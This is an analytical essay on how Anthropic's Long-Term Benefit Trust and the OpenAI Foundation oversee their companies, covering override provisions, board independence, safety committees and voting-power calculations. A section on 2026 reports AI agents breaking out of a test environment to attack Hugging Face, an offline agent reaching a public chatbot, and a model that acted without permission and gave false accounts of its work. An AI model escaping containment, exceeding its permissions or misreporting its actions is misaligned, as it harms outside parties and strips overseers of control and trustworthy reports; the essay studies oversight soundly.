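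After the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, but Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' returns, so they have more reason to hesitate before doing something that might destroy much of the company's value.

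Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, disagreed and told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at the company. Her view seems more consistent with the law, because a duty to consider shareholders doesn't prevent a majority of the board from dismissing a chief executive it no longer trusts.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust has only a limited ability to hold Anthropic accountable for safety. He illustrates the directors' position with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and selling to him at a high price, and their duty to shareholders favored the sale. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider other interests too (Head Topics).

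Anthropic's directors already have to weigh the public's interests. The Trust can affect how much weight those interests get by choosing directors who take them seriously. It can also keep those directors on the board after they make a costly decision.

### Who can overrule the Trust

The main argument that the Trust is powerless rests on "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic disclosed in 2023. These let stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats. Anthropic expected most changes to the structure to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders.

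Anthropic said it included these provisions because the Trust was an experiment and might fail. If the trustees began to appoint incompetent friends, for example, somebody would need a way to stop them. Critics worried that stockholders could use the same provisions against trustees who were doing their job. They argued that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

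How much the stockholders' power to override the Trust matters depends on the voting thresholds and on who owns the votes. Suppose an override took 80% of the votes and the founders owned 22%. All the other stockholders together would have 78%, so investors could not override the Trust without some of the founders' votes. If an override took only two thirds, investors could do it without the founders.

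Critics worried particularly that Amazon's and Google's large holdings might make a supermajority easier to assemble. One critic also asked whether a voting agreement might let someone direct how the Trust cast its Class T votes. Both concerns are weaker after the listing, because Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares and venture investors' voting agreements normally end when a company goes public.

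The billions invested in Anthropic are poor evidence about what the Trust can do, because investors might have put in money even if they thought the Trust could hurt them. A participant quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that if the expected return is high enough, people often back a company that might become worthless. An investor who saw a 10% chance that the Trust would wipe out her stake and a 90% chance of tripling it would still expect to get back 2.7 times her money.

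loops looked for an override in the charter that was in force in early October 2026 and found none. One provision allowed for turning Class T shares into ordinary common shares, but it required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the Trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic was also likely to amend the charter again before the listing, so the absence of an override in October was little guide to what would follow.

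The registration statement, filed later that month, resolved part of the question. thezvi reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E stock, which has no economic rights. Their number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If two employees each own 10,000 shares, and one has pledged 8,000 and the other none, the first gets nearly all of their combined votes.

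In 2023, the critics feared that investors would disable the Trust to protect their returns. The people best placed to overrule the Trust now include the executives supervised by the directors it appoints, and employees who work for those executives. This seriously limits the Trust's independence from management in a dispute over the chief executive's conduct.

Employees might well side with him, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman. But OpenAI's employees had valuable shares to protect and acted within days, in a crisis. Anthropic employees who have pledged much of their stock to charity would lose less personally if its price fell, and some employees joined because of the company's stance on safety. The founders might struggle to persuade them to overrule trustees who were trying to delay a dangerous model.

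An override could also favor caution. If the founders wanted to stop a release but the Trust's directors cared mainly about conventional business success, the founders and employees could protect Anthropic's mission by overruling the trustees. This is plausible, since thezvi expects the Trust to focus more on good corporate governance than on AI safety. Whether an override would make Anthropic more or less cautious depends on whether the founders or the trustees are more careful.

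The employees' votes will lapse when the founders' Class F share does, and the founders will then lose this way to overrule the Trust. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although Class T has its own amendment rules.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to the filing quoted in The Standard. Directors would keep those duties, but nobody with the Trust's mandate would choose who serves.

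### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic's trust agreement reportedly gives this right to the company and to stockholder groups that have held enough of its equity for long enough. Critics of the Trust feared that investors could use lawsuits to control the trustees even without enough votes to change the structure.

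The power to enforce the Trust is narrower than a power to override it. A stockholder who sued would have to argue that the trustees had failed to pursue the Trust's purpose, which includes the public's interests. A complaint that their decisions had lowered the share price should not be enough. One participant in the online debate suggested that the minimum holding period was meant to deter corporate raiders, who could otherwise buy a large stake, force out cautious managers, and sell the shares at a profit before the risks became apparent.

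But only stockholders have a strong incentive to sue. They may object if the trustees are so cautious that the company loses money. If the trustees are too lax, the public is most at risk but apparently can't enforce the Trust. The company could sue to protect its mission, but its management would have little reason to challenge trustees who didn't constrain it.

The trustees may therefore worry more about being sued for intervening than for failing to intervene. Allowing an outside party, such as a public official or an AI safety charity, to enforce the trust would help to balance this. It would also expose the trustees to more lawsuits, which might make good candidates less willing to serve.

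### Slow appointments and few safety specialists

The Trust's supporters can explain some of the delay in filling board seats. Anthropic's search for trustees took a year, and a company should not choose directors hastily. One defender online described the Trust as a backstop that keeps the company committed to its mission, rather than a group that manages it day to day. On this view, an unfilled seat still matters because the trustees could fill it quickly if something went wrong.

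That argument would be more convincing if the trustees had candidates ready. In a crisis, a board can act within hours, as OpenAI's did, and trustees who only then began looking for directors would probably be too late. For at least part of the delay, the existing directors also made decisions without the directors the Trust was entitled to appoint.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how much power the Trust had. After the 2024 timetable became public, its author no longer cared about seeing the exact milestones but was still concerned about investors' power over the Trust. This seems a fair response to the evidence at the time. The later delays revived a different doubt, about whether the trustees would use the power they had.

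The complaint about expertise has become stronger since 2023, because the two trustees with the clearest backgrounds in AI safety have left. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. In a passage that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman worried that the Trust had lost its AI safety experts without replacing them and was also appointing directors from outside the field.

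Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought that the trustees knew foreign policy and economic disruption well but knew less about whether people could keep control of advanced AI. He acknowledged that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that he could judge a technical safety test.

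Stubbs adds scientific experience. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. According to Kahn, Stubbs has also written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI models, which can answer the same question differently each time. He may be good at spotting weak evidence, but he is not a specialist in AI safety.

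Trustees would not need specialist knowledge if they elected directors who had it. The three outsiders in the Trust's seats at the listing came from entertainment, drug development, and business and government. Narasimhan's experience is the most relevant, because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. But neither he nor Liddell, the other member of the safety and risk committee, is an expert in how AI models deceive their testers or escape human control. The committee therefore has to rely on Anthropic's staff on those subjects unless it hires its own advisers.

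## Directors appointed by OpenAI's nonprofit

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's board. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI's company board, so they largely appoint and oversee themselves. In November 2023, when a single nonprofit board still controlled all of OpenAI, that board dismissed Sam Altman.

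### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Three of the six directors were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis, describes the other three as independent.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | On the new board? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | No, but he rejoined later |
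| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president and chair | Absent | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | In favor | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora, a question-and-answer site | In favor | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | In favor | No |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | In favor | No |

Removing a director required a majority of the board, which meant four votes out of six. Brockman was absent and Altman was very unlikely to vote for his own removal, so the other four must all have agreed. The three outside directors therefore needed the vote of Sutskever, who worked for Altman.

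No investor had a seat on the board. The directors were supposed to represent humanity, not OpenAI's financial backers, and they answered only to themselves. If Microsoft and two venture funds had each held a seat, they could have joined Altman and Brockman to outvote the other four directors five to four.

The board soon came under pressure to reverse the decision. By the next day, according to Fan and Nguyen, sources reported that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. On 19 November it instead replaced Mira Murati, its interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. A day later Murati and Sutskever signed the staff's letter against the board, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so the employees risked little by threatening to leave.

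The letter also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Taylor became chair of the new board and now chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. He had never worked at OpenAI, so he would pass most formal tests of independence, but he joined the board through the settlement that reinstated Altman, the chief executive he was to oversee. Altman's supporters did not choose the new board alone, since the old directors had to accept the settlement and one of them, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

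Altman's dismissal is good evidence that directors can act against a chief executive when investors have no board seats. But he soon returned, and three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Directors may now hesitate to dismiss a chief executive again.

It is also unclear whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. They accused him of a lack of candor but gave no details at the time. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return.

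### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. It gave up that plan in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. On 28 October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

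The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board comes from its Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders may also be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the successor.

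OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, other shares that can vote for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. On paper, this makes the Foundation better protected than Anthropic's Trust, which the founders and employees can apparently overrule if they act together.

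The attorneys general also secured a requirement that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety or security issues. The directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in these decisions. If a six-month delay would make a model safer but cost $5 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors would have to balance stockholders' losses against the public benefit, while OpenAI's would have to ignore those losses.

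The difference may be smaller in practice. Taylor (2025) pointed out in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's stake is worth more when the company succeeds, so the Foundation has more to spend on philanthropy. He was not discussing safety decisions, but a director could use the same reasoning to count lost sales as a loss to the mission. She could also argue that a delay would help a less careful rival, and she could make either argument without mentioning stockholders.

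The rule also applies only to "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. If the directors treat a model's price or launch date as an ordinary business matter, they can consider profit.

### Nine people on two boards

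Three people joined the Foundation's board in 2026. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July, as OpenAI considered a 2027 stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, in September.

| Foundation director | Background | Role at OpenAI Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor | Technology executive | Chair |
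| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Director |
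| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a bank | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer |

OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. An advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's papers as a matter of course, whereas Anthropic's trustees depend on what Anthropic chooses or agrees to send them.

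The disadvantage would be clearest if the company's board neglected safety. If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace some of OpenAI Group's directors, and a simple majority decided, they would need six of eleven votes, including four from members of the board they were criticizing. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell, a member of a coalition that opposed the restructuring, saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards.

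The attorneys general allowed most of this overlap. They required only that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the chair of its safety committee. Kolter, the committee's chair, already qualified, and OpenAI appointed Christiano as the second on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published after the first year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

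California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the committee's chair. Read literally, this seems to mean that someone already on the Foundation's board would leave the company's board, but OpenAI appointed a newcomer, Christiano. I don't think the difference matters much, because moving an existing director would have left eight of ten people on both boards, instead of nine of eleven, and Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most of the others.

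Directors who serve on the boards of both the Foundation and the company must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help directors notice when the two organizations' interests conflict, but they will still have to vote on such matters as members of both boards.

### Which directors count as independent

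California's memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or a member of management, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise her judgment. OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a relationship is serious enough to disqualify a director. Only independent directors may serve on its committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance.

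Unlike Nasdaq's rule, this definition has no dollar limits or look-back periods. It would still be useful if OpenAI Group listed on Nasdaq, because the Foundation's power to choose the directors would probably make OpenAI Group a controlled company, which Nasdaq exempts from its requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

Before the new directors joined in 2026, OpenAI described everyone on the Foundation's board except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain accepts that Altman is the only employee or manager on either board, but argues that most of the directors have business interests that could affect their judgment when the mission conflicts with profit. Its examples include Vélez and Vince, whose companies OpenAI features on its website as customers. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, and D'Angelo's Quora runs Poe, an app that offers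 chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals.

Nasdaq's payment limit would probably not stop the two bankers from counting as independent. If OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion a year, Nubank would have to pay it more than $1 billion, or 5% of that revenue, before Vélez failed the test. A smaller contract may not affect him much, since Nubank could buy similar services elsewhere. A bank might also prefer a delayed release to a model that exposed its customers to fraud. I would worry more about a director whose main business depended on OpenAI's next release.

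D'Angelo's vote to dismiss Altman is some evidence against the critics' view. Quora was already running Poe at the time, so the connection did not make him side with management.

OpenAI has mostly replied publicly by defending its whole structure, which Taylor called the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance". When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation also argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthened its governance. Neither statement explains why a particular director's business ties are harmless. OpenAI could explain this by publishing its reasons for classing each director as independent, as the critics have asked.

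### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI formed a safety and security committee that could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its first members. That September, the company made Kolter the committee's chair, removed Altman from the committee, and gave it the power to delay a release.

The attorneys general required the committee to stay within the Foundation and keep its powers. The committee can order changes to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve its actions on safety and security. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) entitle Kolter to attend every meeting of the company's board and its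 committees and to receive all the information its directors regularly get.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused delays at other times. He said the company had not pushed back.

This partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who in 2025 called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). But the critics' review could not establish when or why the committee asked for the delays. The testimony would be strong evidence of independence in fact if the delays lasted two months, but if they lasted two days, OpenAI may have agreed because they caused so little disruption.

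Most of the committee may also sit on the company's board. When Kolter became chair, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all three are still members, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two.

The committee also has to find out about a problem before it can act. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, explained how a warning could fail to reach the directors:

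1. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tests a model and finds a dangerous ability.
2. It reports the finding to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints.
3. The group decides that the danger is not serious and recommends no action.
4. The directors, who rely on these two groups for information, may never learn that anyone was worried.

Caputo proposed that the board approve appointments to both groups, that their members be protected against dismissal, and that OpenAI set aside money for their work. He accepted that this would slow the company down. The directors of 2023 had no part of the company that was independent of the chief executive, and his proposal would also have given them one.

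Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The committee's members all serve part-time. Taylor testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI neglects the Foundation's oversight role, but Taylor had been asked about staff for safety research, so he may not have been describing everything the nonprofit does.

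If the Foundation is short of staff, it could get more from the company. California's memorandum requires the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. However, most of the Foundation directors who would have to demand this help also sit on the company's board.

Outside experts could also help the committee. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organizations would be most useful to the committee if they could report to it without going through management.

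### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had several serious safety failures in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

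The critics could not find out whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as over finished models, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known. A review limited to finished models would have come too late, because the agents did their damage during testing.

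In August OpenAI paused some work on a new model, Astra, whose hacking abilities were approaching the level it classes as critical. It released Astra the following month. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch. The committee therefore presumably approved Astra's release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then.

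On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to be offline, reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system sent an alert. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Eight days later, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had sometimes carried on without asking permission and given false accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes these findings to the company's safety team and quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain.

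The public doesn't know what either board or the committee did in the September pause or the decision to shelve the model. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI described the pause as the company's own decision, one that put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Management may have acted before the committee needed to, perhaps because it expected the committee to object. The committee may also have insisted in private. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't show whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

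### Compared with a separate trust

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects its members? | The trustees, after Anthropic's board chose the first five | Apparently its own directors, including the chief executive |
| How many of the company's directors does it choose? | A majority | All |
| How many of its members sit on the company's board? | None | Nine of eleven |
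| Does it own part of the company? | No | Yes, 26% in October 2025 |
| Who outside it can enforce its duties? | The company and some stockholders | The attorneys general |

The biggest difference between how the Foundation and the Trust choose people is that Altman sits on the Foundation's board. In 2023 a majority of the nonprofit's directors could add or remove board members. If that rule still applies, Altman can vote on who joins the board that appoints the directors who oversee him, unless he recuses himself. Dario Amodei has no vote on who joins the Trust.

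The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its 26% holding was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money themselves, but they might reasonably care about it. Anthropic's trustees don't face this trade-off, but they also don't have a comparable fortune to spend on hiring their own experts.

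The Foundation's strongest advantage is that public officials can enforce its duties. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The attorney general can therefore go to court for people a model might harm, whereas apparently no one can do so under Anthropic's trust agreement.

California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a weakening of its own right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to sue before the change takes effect, but not a veto. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and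 the company's senior managers must be available every quarter.

Oversight by the attorneys general is better suited to corporate changes than to decisions about individual models. OpenAI does not have to give them 21 days' notice of a release, and they depend heavily on OpenAI for information. They also have other interests to consider. California's memorandum begins with the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI contributes to the state, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay there. Voters elect both attorneys general, and their successors may be less interested in how OpenAI governs itself.

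## How a mixed board votes: majorities, ties and committees

Anthropic's five directors in May 2025 were two executives, two directors chosen by the Trust and one investor representative, Yasmin Razavi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). If each group voted together, any two groups could outvote the third, so Razavi would have as much power as either of the other groups despite having only one vote.

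### Measuring a group's power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a group's vote changes the result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published it in 1965 to criticize weighted voting in local government. One county board in New York once had six members with 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needed 16 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it. The other three had five votes between them but could never change the result.

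To calculate the index for a board:

1. List every combination of groups that has enough votes to pass a proposal.
2. In each combination, mark every group that could defeat the proposal by switching sides.
3. Divide each group's marks by the total number of marks.

A proposal needed three votes on Anthropic's board of five.

| Groups in favor | Votes | Groups that could defeat the proposal by switching |
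| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives and investor | 3 | Both |
| Executives and Trust appointees | 4 | Both |
| Investor and Trust appointees | 3 | Both |
| All three | 5 | None |

Each group has two of the six marks, or one third of the power.

A full board of seven would have two executives, one investor and four Trust appointees. Four votes are enough to pass a proposal, so when the Trust appointees vote together, they decide the outcome however the other three directors vote. Those three can pass a proposal only if at least one Trust appointee joins them. The Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, as Zinner reports, but the board had all seven members for only 38 days that spring.

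### An empty seat and the casting vote

Kreps's departure in May 2026 left three Trust appointees on a board of six. A three-to-three vote normally defeats a proposal.

Anthropic's March 2025 charter gave the chief executive an additional vote to break ties among the directors if he was one of them. loops found that he could still break ties under the charter in force in early October 2026.

The executives and Razavi can defeat the three Trust appointees because Dario Amodei can use this casting vote to break the tie. The Trust appointees can still win if either Razavi or the executives join them. Any two groups can therefore win, as in 2025, so each again has one third of the power, and the Trust group has lost control of the board because of one vacancy.

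The vacancy would do less damage if no one had a casting vote. A tie would then defeat a proposal, so the Trust appointees could block any proposal and would need only one ally to pass one. They would have three fifths of the power, and the executives and the investor would have one fifth each.

The casting vote also matters if the directors vote individually. On a full board of seven, each director has one seventh of the power, or about 14%. If one of the other seats is empty, the casting vote more than doubles the share of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to 33%, and each of the other five directors has 13%.

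It is uncertain whether Anthropic kept the casting vote in the new charter it adopted when it listed. If it did, the trustees have a strong reason to fill the vacant seat quickly. The rule would still matter once the seat was filled, because even a full board could tie if a Trust appointee missed a meeting.

### Votes on the chief executive's own job

The March 2025 charter withheld the casting vote whenever the chief executive was "not disinterested" or had a conflict of interest. This exception would certainly apply to a vote on dismissing him, and probably to a vote on his sister's job.

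A vote on delaying a model probably would not create a conflict of interest for Dario Amodei, because Delaware law doesn't usually treat a loss that all stockholders share as a conflict. In that case, he would keep the casting vote on the kind of safety decision where the Trust appointees are most likely to oppose him.

The charter's exception removed only his additional vote, so he could still cast his ordinary one. Under Delaware's default rules, a board meeting needs a majority of all the seats, normally including empty ones, and a proposal needs a majority of the directors present. Suppose the three Trust appointees want to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other three directors don't:

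- If all six attend, the vote is three to three and he keeps his job.
- If he stays away because of his conflict of interest, the vote is three to two and he loses it.
- If only the Trust appointees attend, they can't decide anything, because a board with seven seats needs four directors at a meeting.

A company's bylaws can change these defaults. With all four Trust seats filled, the Trust appointees could hold a meeting and dismiss him without anyone else.

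### When directors don't vote as groups

These calculations make two unrealistic assumptions: that directors in the same group always vote together, and that every combination of groups is equally likely.

Each director has a legal duty to make up her own mind. A Trust appointee who copied the other appointees' votes would have a weaker claim to the legal protection that directors get for informed, disinterested decisions.

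Directors of a public benefit corporation also have more room to disagree. In 2026, CNA reports, a Delaware judge ruled that such companies don't have to get the highest reasonable price when they are up for sale. Two Trust appointees could therefore vote opposite ways on a generous offer from a buyer with a poor safety record, and both be acting lawfully.

Still, the groups matter. TheWrap predicted that directors would remember who had nominated them and why. Razavi probably needs the founders' votes to keep her seat, which makes her more likely to side with the executives than with the Trust appointees. If she always sided with the executives, they would win every tie while they had the casting vote, and an estimate that gives each group one third of the power would overstate the Trust's share.

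Open disagreement on boards is rare. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach studied the board minutes of 11 companies partly owned by the Israeli government in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013) and found that directors disagreed with the chief executive on only about 3% of issues. Some of the agreement may be real, and some may exist because executives dropped proposals they expected to lose after discussing them privately. Either way, the index is most useful for the few decisions on which people seriously disagree.

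OpenAI's board was evenly split between executives and outsiders in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the executives, decided Sam Altman's dismissal by siding with the outsiders. One defection would also change the balance at Anthropic. The table shows how much power the Trust group has if all its members vote together, and how much the rest of the group has if one member always sides with the executives.

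| Board | Trust group united | One member sides with the executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five directors (2-1-2) | One third | None |
| Six directors (2-1-3), casting vote | One third | None |
| Six directors (2-1-3), no casting vote | Three fifths | One fifth |
| Seven directors (2-1-4) | All | One third |

If one director defects to the executives on the board of six, that side has three votes and the casting vote, which is enough to decide everything. On the full board, it would still need one more vote.

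The Trust appointee most likely to differ from the others may be the one whose appointment needs the nominating committee's consent. If that director votes independently, the other three Trust appointees need only one ally to win, but the executives, Razavi and that director can together outvote them. Counting the three Trust appointees as one bloc and the executives as another, the three appointees have half the voting power, and the executives, Razavi and that director have one sixth each.

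### Decisions that need more than a majority

A group that controls ordinary votes may not control votes with a higher threshold. In March 2025, the Trust was entitled to fill three of the five board seats, or 60%. Certain decisions then needed 61% if Razavi, the investors' director, objected. Three Trust appointees could therefore have won an ordinary vote, but for these decisions they would have needed Razavi or another director to agree.

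By the same calculation, the rule left the Trust group with three fifths of the power over those decisions instead of all of it. The public doesn't know whether those decisions included dismissing the chief executive.

Charter amendments that modified the Trust had an even higher threshold. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that they needed approval from at least 75% of the board, in addition to the required stockholder votes. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two Trust appointees, or both executives together, could have blocked an amendment. If the Trust appointees and the executives each voted as a group, Razavi's vote could not have changed the result, because board approval required both groups and their six votes were enough.

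That threshold would help Trust appointees who wanted to protect the Trust but not those who wanted to strengthen it. The threshold comes from an earlier charter, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

### What happens before a vote

Directors can vote only on what comes before them. On about 99% of issues in the Israeli study, management gave the board a single option to accept or reject. A board that sees only a plan to release a model next week may approve it, even if most of its members would have preferred to release it to only a few customers.

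The wording of a proposal can also decide a tie. If no one has a casting vote, a three-to-three split blocks a release that needs the board's approval but allows one that management can make unless the board objects. With a casting vote, the chief executive's side wins under either wording.

Daniela Amodei influences the agenda as chair, and executives also have the advantage of preparing most of the board papers. A director who receives a long safety report the night before a meeting will probably have to trust management's summary. If she receives the full results two weeks earlier, she has time to consult an expert and ask for another test.

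Hastings, the lead independent director, may be able to help. KSL's account of the October filing gives him that title but doesn't describe his powers. At many companies, a lead independent director can review the agenda and call meetings of the independent directors. Hastings could help more if he could also call a meeting of the whole board and require a vote on a subject the chair wanted to avoid.

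Meetings that independent directors hold without management could matter a great deal at Anthropic. The company reportedly classes a majority of its six directors as independent. A majority requires four, so it must count Razavi along with the three outsiders in the Trust's seats. Those four have enough votes to pass an ordinary proposal.

A private discussion among the non-executive directors would not be a board decision, but it would let them find out whether they agree before they meet with the Amodeis. For example, if Razavi told the others that she also doubted a release, they would know they had the votes to stop it.

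### The safety and risk committee

At the October 2026 filing, Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Neither was an Anthropic executive, so management could not outvote them on the committee. KSL's report doesn't mention any power for the committee to delay or stop a model.

Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its authority to a committee. Anthropic's committee could therefore have the final say on releases, as OpenAI's does, or only make recommendations. The difference would matter most when the full board was almost evenly divided.

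If Narasimhan and Liddell's committee can only advise the board, they have to persuade other directors. If they recommended a six-month delay and Hastings agreed, for example, they would have three of six votes and still need Razavi or one of the Amodeis. If the board has instead given the committee authority over releases, the two of them can impose the delay themselves.

The committee's authority might not last through a serious dispute, because a board can usually change a committee's membership or powers. On a board of six, the executives and Razavi could make such a change with the casting vote. On a full board, they would also need a Trust appointee's vote. Protecting the committee in the charter would make it harder to weaken during a dispute about a particular model.

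A committee of two can deadlock because, by default, both members must attend and agree before it can act. If Narasimhan wanted a delay and Liddell didn't, the committee couldn't recommend either course. A third member would solve this and could bring the expertise in AI safety that the other two lack.

### Replacing the people who vote

The Banzhaf index measures power over a single vote, so it leaves out the power to change who votes next time. The trustees have no votes on the board, but they can remove directors they elected.

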